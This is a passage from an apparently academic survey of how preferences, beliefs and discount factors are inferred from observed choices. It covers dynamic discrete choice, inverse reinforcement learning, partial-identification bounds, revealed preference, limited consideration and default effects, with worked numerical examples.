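$$R_h(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h(s')-h(s).$$

In each period, the change in effect subtracts the $h$ of the present situation from the person's reward and adds the discounted $h$ of the next one. Over a lifetime, each added term cancels the term subtracted in the following period, leaving only $-h(s_0)$. The person's choices cannot affect this term, because the person is already in $s_0$. The change lowers the long-run value $Q(s,a)$ by $h(s)$ for every action in situation $s$, so the differences between actions and the choice probabilities stay the same.

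This is *potential shaping*, which Rawat and Rust trace to Ng and colleagues in 1999. Conversely, with the discount factor and transition probabilities fixed, every reward function that yields the observed policy is a shaped version of the true one, as Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Setting $h=V$ makes the shaped reward equal to the logarithm of the policy.

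Knowing the exact form of the ambiguity is useful because some questions have the same answer for every shaped version of the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the difference in value between two policies does not depend on the shaping, which moves the value of every policy by the same amount. An analyst can therefore compare two gym schedules using $\ln\pi$ as if it were the true reward. The comparison has to use the man's own discount factor and the same transition probabilities, and it generally fails if the environment changes.

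### Observed choices in place of a solved model

Hotz and Miller avoided solving the decision problem again for every candidate reward function by using data on what people do in later situations. To estimate what the future is worth to someone choosing today, an analyst can look up how often people in each possible next situation took each action and calculate the expected payoffs from those frequencies.

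Their simplest illustration is a couple deciding each period whether to be sterilised. The choice is irreversible, so its long-run value depends only on the children the couple already has. Rearranging the formula for choice probabilities gives the value of arriving in the next situation:

$$V(s')=Q(s',\text{sterilise})-\ln\pi(\text{sterilise}\,|\,s').$$

If 5% of couples in situation $s'$ choose sterilisation, having the choice is worth $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$ units more than sterilisation. If half of them choose it, the difference is 0.69. To value one more fertile period, the analyst needs the chance of a birth and the share of couples who choose sterilisation next period. The analyst does not have to work out the couple's best plan for the decades that follow. Hotz and Miller applied the method to a fuller model of contraception, using a sample of white married couples from the National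 Fertility Survey of 1975.

The analyst can therefore infer rewards without simulating the person, which takes much less computation. But the method still assumes that the couple chose optimally, however hard the problem was. It also treats couples in the same recorded situation as interchangeable. If some of them have a lasting dislike of surgery that the survey doesn't record, the average frequency of a choice is not the probability that any one couple will make it. Some situations are also rare, which makes their estimated frequencies noisy. Rawat and Rust point out that this noise makes the original method less precise than solving the model, though later researchers recovered the lost precision by repeating the two steps.

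Magnac and Thesmar show that assuming an irreversible choice or a final period does not by itself help identify preferences, though an irreversible choice does make the computation easier.

Hotz and Miller say that to predict how someone would respond to a new regime, the analyst must find other people who already behave as that person would under it. If there are none, the analyst seems to have to compute the optimal decision rule after all.

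### An action whose reward the analyst knows

The most common way to pick one reward function is to fix the reward of one action, the anchor, in every situation, usually at zero. Economists often call this a normalisation, as if it only changed the units of measurement. It supplies $J$ of the $J+1$ missing restrictions, and the known discount factor supplies the last. The analyst can calculate the anchor action's long-run value from its reward and observed frequency, use the log ratios to get the other actions' long-run values, and then subtract the discounted future value from each to get its reward.

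Sometimes the anchor is believable. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serial fiction, who can stop at any episode. Lee and colleagues set the reward for stopping at zero and assumed that readers who stop do not come back. If the anchor's true reward is not zero but is the same in every situation, the error matters little, because all the inferred rewards are off by that same amount.

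The error is worse when the anchor's reward varies. In an invented example, the smoker is hooked on any day after he has smoked, and not hooked otherwise. Refraining while hooked gives him a reward of -1, from withdrawal. Smoking gives him a reward of 0.5 on any day, and his discount factor is 0.9. An analyst who sets the reward for refraining to zero throughout will infer the rewards in the last column of the table.

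| Situation | Action | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Refrain | 0 | 0 |
| Free | Smoke | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Hooked | Refrain | −1 | 0 |
| Hooked | Smoke | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Both sets of rewards predict that he smokes on about 55% of the days when he is free and 77% of the days when he is hooked. He actually enjoys every cigarette equally and dreads withdrawal, but the analyst concludes that he dislikes the first cigarette and likes the later ones. A treatment that eliminated withdrawal would lead him to smoke on 62% of days, whether or not he had smoked the day before. The analyst's rewards can't predict this effect because they don't include withdrawal.

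Van der Laan and colleagues show that any rule fixing the average reward in each situation selects a unique reward function, so the analyst need not single out an action. For example, the rule could require the rewards in each situation to sum to zero. Different rules can select different reward functions, so we learn little about the person from uniqueness alone. An average that came from measured rewards would add evidence.

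### The distribution of what the analyst cannot see

The figure of 1.386 for the gym-goer depends on the Gumbel distribution. If the shocks followed a normal distribution with the same spread, attendance of 80% would imply a gap of about 1.53. At a discount factor of 0.7, even this small difference changes the immediate advantage of exercise from −0.01 to 0.13, turning a slight dislike into a slight liking. The two estimates differ more for actions that people almost always take. At 99.9%, the Gumbel distribution implies a gap of 6.91 and the normal distribution implies 5.61.

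Choices alone do not reveal which distribution is right. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, report Norets and Tang's result that, without an assumed distribution, even a model whose rewards follow a known formula has a range of possible discount factors instead of a unique one. If the analyst assumes almost nothing about the distribution, every discount factor from 0 up to 1 remains possible.

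The model also requires the shocks to be independent from one period to the next. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say it is made for computational convenience. An engine that rattles this month will probably still rattle next month, and a man who dislikes gyms will dislike them all year. Suppose the 80% is an average over two kinds of men in equal numbers, one attending on 95% of evenings and the other on 65%. Their gaps in long-run value are 2.94 and 0.62, but the 80% average gives a single gap of 1.386, which is wrong for both.

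Magnac and Thesmar analyse a case with two hidden types whose tastes differ permanently. The behaviour of one type is almost arbitrary within limits set by the overall frequencies. They recover unique rewards by assuming that the types differ by a constant amount and that this difference disappears after a certain date. They still take the discount factor and the share of each type as known.

### What the person expects to happen

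The gym-goer's choice depends on how he expects to feel tomorrow, which may differ from how he will actually feel. Most studies assume *rational expectations*, meaning that a person's beliefs match the actual transition probabilities. The analyst can then estimate the beliefs by counting how often each transition occurs.

Suppose exercise makes him feel better only half the time, but he believes it always does. His discount factor is 0.9, so he expects a discounted benefit of 1.8, and his true immediate reward from exercise is −0.414 relative to staying at home. The analyst, using the actual frequency, subtracts only 0.9 and infers a reward of 0.486. The analyst therefore concludes that he likes exercise, when in fact he dislikes it and overestimates its benefits. Observing more evenings would not correct the error, because his choices depend on his beliefs and rewards only through their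 combined effect on long-run value.

Rational expectations is demanding even for sensible people. In Magnac and Thesmar's version, it includes knowing in advance about shocks that hit everyone, such as a recession. People might learn the odds by watching others in their position, but they can't learn this way about an action that nobody in that position ever takes.

Dropping the assumption that a person's beliefs about transitions are correct adds many unknowns. With ten possible situations and two actions, the person has 200 believed transition probabilities, while the data determine only ten independent choice probabilities, one for each situation. An analyst can make progress only by restricting the beliefs, the rewards or both.

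In professional tennis, an analyst can reasonably claim to know the rewards. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on how servers choose the direction of their serve. The situation is the score within the game, and the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With these rewards fixed, Anderson and colleagues could use the servers' choices to infer their beliefs about how each kind of serve affects the chance of winning. They also had to assume that those beliefs follow a formula with a limited number of parameters. If a server was saving energy for the next game, some of that motive would appear in the estimates as a mistaken belief about where to serve.

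Few situations outside sport have rewards as clear as these. An analyst would have to decide whether the smoker knows the risk of lung cancer and accepts it, or underrates it, and his cigarette purchases are consistent with either.

### How much the person cares about the future

Researchers usually set the discount factor by convention. Hao and colleagues report that most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, while studies that estimate it often find lower values. As the gym example shows, a wrong discount factor can reverse the sign of an inferred preference.

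An appealing way to estimate how much people value the future is to find two situations in which an action has the same immediate reward but different later consequences, and see whether people behave differently. Abbring and Daljord give an example from Medicare Part D, the American scheme that insures older people's prescription drugs. In data studied by Finkelstein and colleagues, patients paid 25% of their drug costs while their total for the year was between \$275 and \$2,510, and the whole cost from there up to \$5,726. A prescription costs the same today for someone whose total is \$1,000 as for someone whose total is \$2,400, but the second person is close to losing the subsidy, so if she cuts back, she must be taking future costs into account.

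The assumption that the immediate reward is the same in both situations is an *exclusion restriction*. Call the situations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and let $a_0$ be an anchor action with a reward of zero. Subtracting the log ratio in one situation from that in the other removes the immediate reward and leaves

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a|s_1)}{\pi(a_0|s_1)}-\ln\frac{\pi(a|s_2)}{\pi(a_0|s_2)}=\gamma\,D(\gamma).$$

$D(\gamma)$ measures how much more the action improves the person's future in $s_1$ than in $s_2$. Everything in the equation except $\gamma$ comes from the data. But $D$ also depends on $\gamma$, because the value of the next period includes the discounted value of later periods, so the equation can have several solutions.

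Abbring and Daljord prove that the solutions are isolated points, with only finitely many below any limit less than 1. In their example with three situations and two actions, a person takes one action 50% of the time in one situation and 49% in another, and discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit exactly. Both fit because a person who cares little about a future that depends heavily on the choice can behave the same way as a person who cares a great deal about a future that depends on it less. An analyst who fixed the discount factor at 0.95 by convention would find nothing in these data to suggest 0.34.

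An exclusion restriction of this kind is not enough for a unique answer, though many applied researchers had believed it was, and some cited Magnac and Thesmar in support. Their theorem does give a unique discount factor, but under a different restriction, which requires the difference in value between two plans to stay constant. In the first plan, the person takes the action now, takes the reference action next period and then chooses optimally. The second plan is the same except that the person takes the reference action now instead. Abbring and Daljord object that it is hard to think of a natural experiment that would hold this difference constant.

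In some problems the two restrictions are equivalent, and the solution is unique. Once Zurcher replaces an engine, for example, the bus's earlier mileage no longer matters. $D$ then does not depend on $\gamma$, and the equation has at most one solution. The analyst still has to find two mileages at which running the bus costs the same, and Abbring and Daljord admit that this is questionable for Zurcher. A similar result holds for a firm deciding whether to serve a market, if entry is costly. If entry and exit are free, the firm can maximise each period's profit separately, and the analyst cannot infer its patience from its choices.

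An exclusion restriction has an advantage over an anchor because it can make the model testable. The unrestricted model can fit any data, but with an exclusion restriction added, sometimes no discount factor fits, and the analyst then knows that something is wrong. A false restriction may still pass this test and yield a wrong discount factor, in which case the analyst can detect the error only by using outside knowledge.

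Hao and colleagues instead use the general shape of the reward function to learn about the discount factor. Economic theory often implies that a firm's profit rises with the price of what it sells, or doubles when all prices double. Enough equalities like the doubling rule can reduce the possible discount factors to at most $J-1$ values, and inequalities like the rise in profit narrow them to one or more intervals. The method can work without an anchor action, and it can sometimes identify the discount factor even when the rewards remain ambiguous.

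The method was tried on farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For fields where corn followed corn about 40% of the time, assuming that the reward rises with market profitability put the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. This interval is fairly wide, but it lies entirely below the conventional values. The result is only as convincing as the assumption about the reward's shape. That assumption seems safe for a farmer and profits, but it is much harder to say what shape a smoker's reward for cigarettes must have.

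### Present bias

So far the discount factor has been a single number, applied equally to each period of delay. Many economists instead describe people as *present-biased*, meaning that they apply an extra discount $b$ below 1 to everything after today, so a reward $t$ periods away has weight $b\gamma^t$. Such a person plans to start work tomorrow but, when tomorrow comes, prefers to wait again. A sophisticated person foresees this, while a fully naive one expects to be free of the bias from tomorrow onwards.

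Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show that putting a task off until the deadline is not good evidence of present bias. They consider someone who can complete a task at any time before a deadline, with a net benefit drawn at random each period from the same distribution. The analyst sees when the person completes the task but not the benefits. In this model, the chance of completing the task, given that it is still undone, rises towards the deadline. They also prove that, for any record in which that chance never falls and any time preferences, some distribution of benefits explains the record perfectly, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive.

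Two very different people can leave the same record, as an invented example shows. Ana and Ben each have two days to file a form that will later bring them 10. The effort of filing varies from day to day. For Ana it is 2 with probability 0.2, 8 with probability 0.3 and 12 with probability 0.5. For Ben it is 1, 4 and 6 with the same probabilities. Ana has no present bias, while Ben gives half weight to anything after today. Neither discounts the future in any other way.

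On the last day, Ana files if the cost is below 10. On the first day, she files only if the cost is 2, because filing at 8 would gain her 2 and waiting is worth 2.2. The later benefit feels like 5 to Ben. On the last day, he files at a cost of 1 or 4 and gives up at 6. On the first day, he files at 1 but waits at 4, because filing at 4 feels like a gain of 1 and waiting feels like a gain of 1.8. So both file with probability 0.2 on the first day and, if they haven't yet filed, 0.5 on the second.

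Ana makes no mistakes. Judged without the extra discount, Ben delays when he should file and gives up on a form that is worth the effort. Leaving out the discount is a normative assumption. By that standard, if a helper made both of them file on the first day, however much effort the form took, Ben's expected gain would rise from 4.68 to 5.6 and Ana's would fall from 3.36 to 1.2.

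## Computing bounds when the decision process is left open

Ana and Ben leave the same filing record, so an analyst who sees only the record must either assume something to tell them apart or report only what holds for both. The economist Charles Manski has argued for decades that empirical work should start with the second approach. The analyst begins with assumptions that few people would dispute and reports the full range of possibilities consistent with them and the data. The analyst then adds stronger assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see how much each one narrows the range and decide whether they believe it. The reason for this order is what Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility, which says that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (Scheid, Wan and colleagues,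 2026) credits him with making the bounds themselves a target of statistical inference.

### How a range narrows

Suppose 70% of a large group choose option A over option B, and an analyst wants to know what share prefer A. Some people chose without paying attention and may have picked the option they like less. If at most a share $L$ of the group were inattentive, then at most a share $L$ chose against their own preference. The share who prefer A is therefore between $0.7-L$, if all of those people picked A while preferring B, and $0.7+L$ (or 1, if that is smaller), if they all picked B while preferring A. The analyst can be certain that a majority prefers A only if $L$ is below 0.2.

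The table shows what further assumptions would add.

| Assumption | Share who prefer A |
|---|---|
| None about attention | 0% to 100% |
| At most 20% of the group are inattentive | 50% to 90% |
| At most 20% are inattentive among those who prefer A, and likewise among those who prefer B | 62.5% to 87.5% |
| Exactly 20% of each of those two groups are inattentive, and they toss a coin | 75% |
| Everyone pays attention | 70% |

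If inattention causes at most a fifth of the people who prefer A, and at most a fifth of those who prefer B, to choose wrongly, then a majority must prefer A. If 62.5% prefer A, then 37.5% prefer B, and a fifth of these, or 7.5% of everyone, can pick A by mistake, which gives the observed 70%. If fewer than 62.5% preferred A, there would be too few mistakes to reach 70%. The two strongest assumptions each give an exact answer, but the answers differ, and we can't tell from the choices alone which is right.

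Each range in the table is *sharp*, meaning that it contains every value the data and the assumption allow and no others. For a group with at most 20% inattentive, the range from 40% to 95% would also be correct, but it would not be sharp, because no such group could produce the observed choices if only 45% preferred A. Bounds that are not sharp are often easier to compute and still contain the true value if the assumption holds, but they include values that the data and the assumption rule out.

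### What purchases rule out

An analyst can use bounds to answer Samuelson's question of whether a change in prices has left a consumer better off, without a formula for her preferences. The analyst assumes only that the consumer has stable preferences, likes having more, and buys the best basket she can afford. In an invented example, apples and loaves of bread both cost \$1 in the first week, and a shopper buys 6 apples and 4 loaves for \$10. In the second week apples still cost \$1 but bread costs \$2, and she buys 7 apples and 1 loaf for \$9. She could have bought the second basket in the first week for \$8 and had money left over, so she was better off in the first week.

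At the new prices, she would have to spend between \$10 and \$14 to be as well off as before. A budget of \$14 is enough because it buys the old basket. Less than \$10 is too little because no price has fallen, so she could have bought any basket that now costs less than \$10 for less than \$10 in the first week, and she chose something else. The better apples substitute for bread, the closer the amount is to \$10.

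*Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) sets out the general rule. The basket a person buys is at least as good as any other she could have afforded, and strictly better than any that would have left her with money to spare. Afriat proved in 1967 that some preference explains a finite record of prices and purchases exactly when these comparisons never form a cycle that includes a strict comparison. Suppose that in a third week apples cost \$4 and bread \$1, and the shopper pays \$29 for 7 apples and 1 loaf when her original basket would have cost \$28. Her purchases now rank each basket above the other, so no stable preference fits them. Varian extended this approach in 1982, using purchases to bound preferences and demand without assuming a formula for either.

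Economists usually also assume that preferences are *convex*, which means that a mixture of two options is at least as good as the worse of them. With ordinary prices this assumption adds nothing testable, because any record that passes Afriat's test also fits a convex preference. Choices can contradict it when the price per unit changes with the amount bought, or when people choose among other kinds of options. For example, someone who strictly prefers both two and six gym visits a week to four can't have a convex preference, since four is a mixture of two and six.

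Quah and Tang give a test for the general case. It starts with any finite list of options, adds all their mixtures, then adds everything the person is known to like at least as much as something already included, and repeats these steps. If her preference is convex, nothing in the enlarged collection can be worse than the worst option on the original list. So if she is known to prefer every option on the list to something in the collection, no convex preference fits the record. Their algorithm needs at most one check for each option known to be preferred to another, so 30 such options need at most 30 checks, while testing every possible list of them would take about a billion. If the record passes, the analyst can conclude that the person prefers one option to another when every convex preference that fits the record ranks them that way.

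Quah and Tang applied the test to 103 people who each faced 37 pairs of lotteries and could choose either lottery or a mixture of the two. For 100 of these people, some preference that favours better chances of more money fits every choice, and for the same 100, so does a convex preference of this kind. If the preference must also favour less risky lotteries, the number falls to 20, or 19 with convexity. Quah and Tang then allowed for mistakes by dropping up to two choices per person, and 72 people passed this stricter test, or 57 with convexity. Assuming risk aversion would narrow the set of possible preferences considerably, but the analyst would have to treat at least one choice by each of 83 people as a mistake.

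Even complete data on how often people choose each option from every menu may not determine the distribution of preferences in a population. Suppose everyone prefers hot drinks to cold ones, half prefer tea to coffee, and half prefer cola to juice. Choice frequencies can't show whether the people who prefer tea also prefer cola, because anyone offered tea or coffee chooses a hot drink and doesn't reveal which cold drink they prefer. For lotteries, Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that such data do determine the distribution if everyone maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the values of the prizes.

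Lin (2026) shows in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* that the distribution stays unique when that assumption is relaxed to let people also differ in how much they mind disappointing outcomes. Under another modest extension, in which prizes carry weights as well as values, the distribution is unique with three possible prizes but not with four or more. The number of extra parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether an assumption is strong enough.

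### Options the person never considered

The shopper's choices reveal her preferences only if she knew what she could buy. If she noticed only one option, picking it reveals nothing about what she prefers. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) derive bounds on preferences when people may have overlooked some options. They assume only that each person considered at least a certain number of options, and they let the options she considered depend in any way on her tastes.

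They studied 111,890 American households buying car insurance. Each household chose a deductible, the part of a repair bill that it would pay itself, from \$100, \$200, \$250, \$500 and \$1,000. A household that considered at least three of these must have picked one of its three favourites, since at most two options were missing. The share of households that chose \$100 therefore can't exceed the share for whom \$100 ranks among the top three. More generally, if $D$ is the number of options and $\kappa$ the smallest number anyone considered, then for every group of options $K$,

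$$\Pr(\text{choice is in } K)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{at least one of the } D-\kappa+1 \text{ best options is in } K).$$

The left side of each inequality comes from the data, and the right side depends on the distribution of preferences. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that these inequalities together give sharp bounds.

The model leaves open how households notice options, but its other assumptions are quite specific. Households maximise expected utility, and their risk aversion follows a flexible family of distributions and does not vary with price or accident risk among otherwise similar households. Barseghyan and colleagues express risk aversion as the amount a household would pay, above the expected loss of \$100, to avoid a 10% chance of losing \$1,000. At the average level of risk aversion, this premium lies between \$62 and \$307, including a margin for sampling error.

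Two models that specify how households notice options give much narrower ranges. If each household considers a random selection of options, the premium is \$115 to \$117. If each deductible has its own chance of being noticed, it is \$211 to \$216. Both ranges fall inside the wider one, but the data still reject the first model, because it puts the premium for a household a quarter of the way up the scale of risk aversion at \$86 to \$88, while the weaker assumptions allow at most \$78. An earlier study of Israeli drivers found an average premium of \$267, which many economists would consider implausibly high. That figure also falls inside the wider range, so the results show that high risk aversion isn't needed to explain the choices, but they don't rule it out.

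Households' choice of the \$200 deductible is the best evidence that some of them overlooked options. Moving from \$100 to \$200 lowered the price of the policy by as much as moving from \$200 to \$250. A household willing to accept \$100 more exposure for that saving should accept another \$50 for the same saving. Under the model, almost no household that considered all five options would choose \$200, yet 15.2% of households chose it, more than chose \$100 and \$250 combined. With the further assumption that the number of options a household considers is unrelated to its risk aversion, at least 76% of households must have considered fewer than five.

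The bounds become less informative as other influences on the choice grow. When Barseghyan and colleagues added random shocks to the value of each deductible, small shocks made little difference, but shocks half as large as the typical price gap between neighbouring deductibles widened the bounds so much that every household might have been indifferent to risk. Stronger assumptions about attention can restore a unique answer. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2019) gives conditions under which this works even if what people notice depends on their preferences.

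### Menus chosen by someone else

Even when people consider every option they are shown, their choices may mislead an analyst if someone who knows their tastes chose those options. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives the example of a food-delivery app. Half the users prefer a sushi restaurant and half a pizzeria. The app adds an expensive new sushi restaurant, which nobody orders from, to the feeds of 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. Among users who see only the two original restaurants, 10% order from the original sushi restaurant. Among those who also see the expensive one, 90% do. An analyst might well conclude that the expensive restaurant works as a decoy, although adding it changed nobody's choice.

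Wang proves that if menus can depend on tastes in any way, every possible record fits a population of perfectly rational people. The analyst can explain each choice by supposing that the app showed that menu to people who like the chosen option best. The analyst therefore can't use the record to test rationality, but can still get bounds from it by assuming rationality. This also requires knowing how often each menu appeared, which companies usually store and researchers often ignore.

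In the example, half the users saw each feed. Of all users, 5% saw the short feed and ordered from the original sushi restaurant, and 45% saw the long feed and ordered from it. All of them could have ordered pizza, so at least 50% of users prefer that restaurant to the pizzeria. The other 50% ordered pizza when they could have had sushi, so if everyone saw the short feed, exactly 50% would order from the original sushi restaurant. If everyone saw the long feed, the share would be between 45% and 50%, because the 5% who chose sushi from the short feed might have preferred the expensive place.

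Wang points out that under these bounds the decoy effect is at most zero. But this follows from assuming rationality, since a rational person never switches to an option because a worse one has appeared. If real decoy effects exist, an analyst using these bounds would attribute them to the app's targeting. The method shows that the 90% figure doesn't prove that users are irrational, but it can't show that they are rational.

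With data from several cities, we can compute exact answers instead of bounds if the app uses the same rule everywhere, the rule depends only on what the app expects a user to choose from each menu, and tastes differ enough between cities. There must also be at least as many cities as options on the menu. Unlike rationality alone, these assumptions can be tested together. They fail if, for example, they imply a probability greater than one.

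### Defaults and other frames

A person's choice can also change when the options stay the same and only their presentation differs. In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel proposed that an analyst record the presentation, or *frame*, along with the menu, and rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, in any frame the analyst includes. If the person's choice between two options varies with the frame, the analyst leaves them unranked. The resulting ranking is incomplete, but the analyst does not have to decide which frame reveals the person's true preference. The analyst may exclude frames in which the person plainly misunderstood the options, but that exclusion is a normative assumption.

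Usually, the analyst sees each person in only one frame. Goldin and Reck showed in 2020 what can still be learned about a population in this case. Suppose an employer randomly divides its staff into two groups. In one, people must opt in to a pension plan, and 40% enrol. In the other, the employer enrols everyone who doesn't opt out, and 85% stay in. Because the division is random, the analyst can treat the groups as having the same mix of people. Three further assumptions give the bounds:

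- Each employee has a preference about enrolling that doesn't depend on the default.
- The default never pushes anyone away from itself, so nobody who would opt in would also opt out.
- Anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults is choosing what she prefers.

It follows that the 40% who opt in would also stay in, and that the 15% who opt out would also have failed to opt in. The remaining 45% go along with whichever default they get. Their preferences are unknown, so the share of all staff who prefer to enrol is at least 40%, if none of the 45% do, and at most 85%, if all of them do. Among the 55% who choose consistently, the share is exact:

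$$\frac{0.40}{0.40+0.15}\approx 0.73.$$

Applying the 73% to everyone requires a fourth assumption, that people who follow defaults have the same preferences as people who don't. People might follow the default because they care little either way, or because they are too short of time to deal with pensions, and these groups could want quite different things. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a majority of the staff prefers to enrol, which holds as long as more than about 22% of those who follow the default prefer to enrol (10 of the 45 percentage points).

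The second assumption also matters, because some employees might resent being enrolled automatically and opt out for that reason, though they would have opted in if left alone. Up to 15% of the staff could be like this without contradicting the data. Allowing for that whole range widens the bounds to between 25% and 100%, and even among consistent choosers the share could be anywhere from 73% to 100%.

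The third assumption is normative. Comparing frames reveals only the mistakes that vary with the frame. The smoker from earlier sections would probably smoke whether his cigarettes were on the table or in a drawer, so this method would count him as a consistent chooser who wants to smoke, even if smoking is a mistake he makes in both frames.

### Shocks of unknown shape

In the dynamic models of the previous section, the analyst knows the distribution of the shocks. An old example, retold by Scheid and colleagues, shows how much predictions can depend on that distribution. Half of all commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The city then adds a red bus that is identical apart from its colour. If each option gets an independent Gumbel shock, the standard formula predicts that a third of commuters will choose each, so the share who drive falls from 50% to 33%. We would expect it to stay at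 50%, since people who prefer driving to the blue bus should also prefer it to the red one. If we assume only that commuters are rational, the share could be anything from 0% to 50%, because the new bus might attract drivers but can't make bus riders start driving.

In dynamic models, an analyst can leave the distribution of the shocks open and keep every reward function that fits under some distribution. For example, the gym-goer attends on 80% of evenings, and the benefit he expects the next day is worth 1.8 to him tonight, after discounting. Suppose the gym sometimes charges an unexpected fee. He attends on 60% of evenings when the fee costs him the equivalent of 1, and on 35% when it costs him the equivalent of 2. Let $g$ be the long-run value of going minus the long-run value of staying at home when there is no fee. The analyst assumes that the shocks have the same distribution whatever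 the fee, and that they favour the gym as often as they favour home.

He attends more than half the time at a fee of 1, so $g-1$ is positive, and less than half the time at a fee of 2, so $g-2$ is negative. The gap therefore lies between 1 and 2. Subtracting the 1.8 for tomorrow leaves an immediate advantage of exercise over staying at home between −0.8 and 0.2, so the analyst can't tell whether he enjoys exercise more or less than an evening at home.

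We can determine whether he enjoys exercise less than staying at home if we also assume that the shocks to the two options are independent draws from the same distribution, whatever its shape. The difference between the shocks is then symmetric around zero, so since he attends on 35% of evenings when the gap is $g-2$, he would attend on 65% if the gap were $2-g$. He attends on only 60% when the gap is $g-1$, so $2-g$ must be larger than $g-1$, which means $g$ is below 1.5. The immediate advantage is therefore between −0.8 and −0.3, so he does enjoy exercise less than staying at home. Assuming a Gumbel distribution gives a value of −0.414, but the negative sign follows without that stronger assumption.

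The calculation is harder for someone like Zurcher, because the distribution of shocks also affects what the future is worth to him. The more his circumstances vary from month to month, the more he gains from being able to decide later. Norets and Shimizu (2023), in *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, report that Norets and Tang showed how to compute the identified set when there are two actions. A similar method exists in principle for more actions, but it is computationally very difficult.

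Norets and Shimizu avoid this problem by modelling the unknown distribution as a blend of Gumbel distributions, without fixing the number of components. Such a blend can exactly reproduce the choice probabilities of any other distribution, and it keeps the convenient formulas. On Rust's bus data, their estimates agree with Norets and Tang's earlier ones. In a model of when employees see a doctor or stay off work, dropping the Gumbel assumption made both the estimated preferences and the predictions for untried policies more uncertain. Their simulations show that the standard model can be misleading when the shocks are not Gumbel, especially in its predictions for untried policies. Their method is Bayesian, so it updates prior probabilities with the data. More data will concentrate the result on the identified set, but the relative weights within the set still depend on the prior.

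### When a narrow range is a warning

A false assumption can produce a misleadingly narrow range. Suppose again that 70% of a group choose A over B, and that 51% of a similar group choose A when the same options appear in reverse order. The analyst assumes that preferences don't depend on the order and that at most 10% of people are inattentive. The share who prefer A is then between 60% and 80% based on the first group, and between 41% and 61% based on the second. Only values from 60% to 61% fit both, so the analyst seems to know the answer to within one percentage point.

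If up to 30% of people are inattentive, the correct range is 40% to 81%, and A may not have majority support at all. The earlier range looked precise because the two figures disagreed. If both had been 70%, it would have been 20 points wide. If the second group's figure had been 45% instead of 51%, no value would have satisfied both conditions, and the empty set would at least have been a sign that something was wrong. Ranges are narrowest when the assumptions nearly contradict the data.

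Ponomareva and Tamer drew attention to this problem in 2011 with a simpler model, in which the analyst fits a straight line to quantities known only within ranges. If the true relationship is curved, very few straight lines may pass through all the ranges, and the analyst may mistake this for precise knowledge. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (Kaido and Molinari, 2024) credits Andrews and Kwon (2024) with showing that false assumptions can make confidence sets misleadingly narrow while specification tests have little power to detect the error. Passing such a test is therefore only weak evidence that the assumptions are true.

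Some distributions of risk aversion satisfy all the inequalities in the insurance study, so its assumptions are consistent with the data. But Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that every household considered at least three deductibles, which is the highest minimum for which this is true. They chose three to stay close to the usual assumption that people consider every option, but it also gives the narrowest bounds of any minimum consistent with the data. Assuming that some households considered only two deductibles would probably give a wider range than \$62 to \$307.

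Bounds can also be too narrow because of how the analyst computes them. A computer can't try every possible preference, so researchers often use a finite grid. Scheid and colleagues point out that a grid can cut off the ends of the range, because the preferences that produce the extreme values may fall between grid points. They prove that when the data impose $r$ restrictions, a population with at most $r+2$ kinds of preference can produce any value in the range. The analyst can therefore search only populations with that few kinds of preference, provided that the preferences can vary freely.

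When the set is empty, one remedy is to relax the assumptions just enough for something to fit. In the example with 70% and 45%, this means allowing 12.5% of people to be inattentive instead of 10%, and the only share that then fits is 57.5%. If preferences are stable, inattention must be at least 12.5% to explain the data. But we can't conclude that the share is 57.5%, because nothing suggests that inattention is at its minimum.

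Kaido and Molinari instead look for the parameter values whose predictions come closest to the observed choices. The set of such values is never empty, and they show how to build confidence sets that account properly for sampling error whether or not the model is correct. If the model is wrong, however, these confidence sets cover the values that make it fit best, and the person's actual preferences may not be among them.

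## Checking whether the remaining ambiguity changes the decision

The size of the identified set doesn't matter if every reward function in it implies the same answer to the analyst's question. The commuter who takes the train on 73% of mornings could have rewards of 1 for the train and 0 for the bus, or 11 and 10. Both pairs imply that she prefers the train, and that she would take it on 62% of mornings if a fare rise reduced the train's reward by 0.5. But the pairs differ in how much she enjoys commuting, so we can't infer from her choices whether she enjoys it more than her neighbour does.

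### One test from two literatures

Econometricians and IRL researchers have arrived at the same test for harmless ambiguity. Skalse and Abate state it by sorting all possible reward functions in two ways. Sorting by behaviour puts two reward functions in the same group if they would produce the same policy. Sorting by use puts them in the same group if they give the same answer to the analyst's question. The ambiguity is harmless if every behaviour group fits inside a single answer group, or, in mathematical terms, if the partition made by the data refines the partition made by the use. With $f$ as the behavioural model and $g(R)$ as the answer that reward function $R$ gives, the condition is

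$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2)\quad\text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

It follows that summarising the data never helps. If the commuter's complete policy can't answer a question, neither can her monthly totals.

In econometrics the question is usually a counterfactual, such as what people would do under a new tax. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, call a counterfactual identified when every model that fits the data predicts the same response to it. A counterfactual can be identified even when the rewards are not. Both versions of the test assume that the behavioural model is right, since agreement among the candidates is little reason to trust the result if the true reward function is not one of them.

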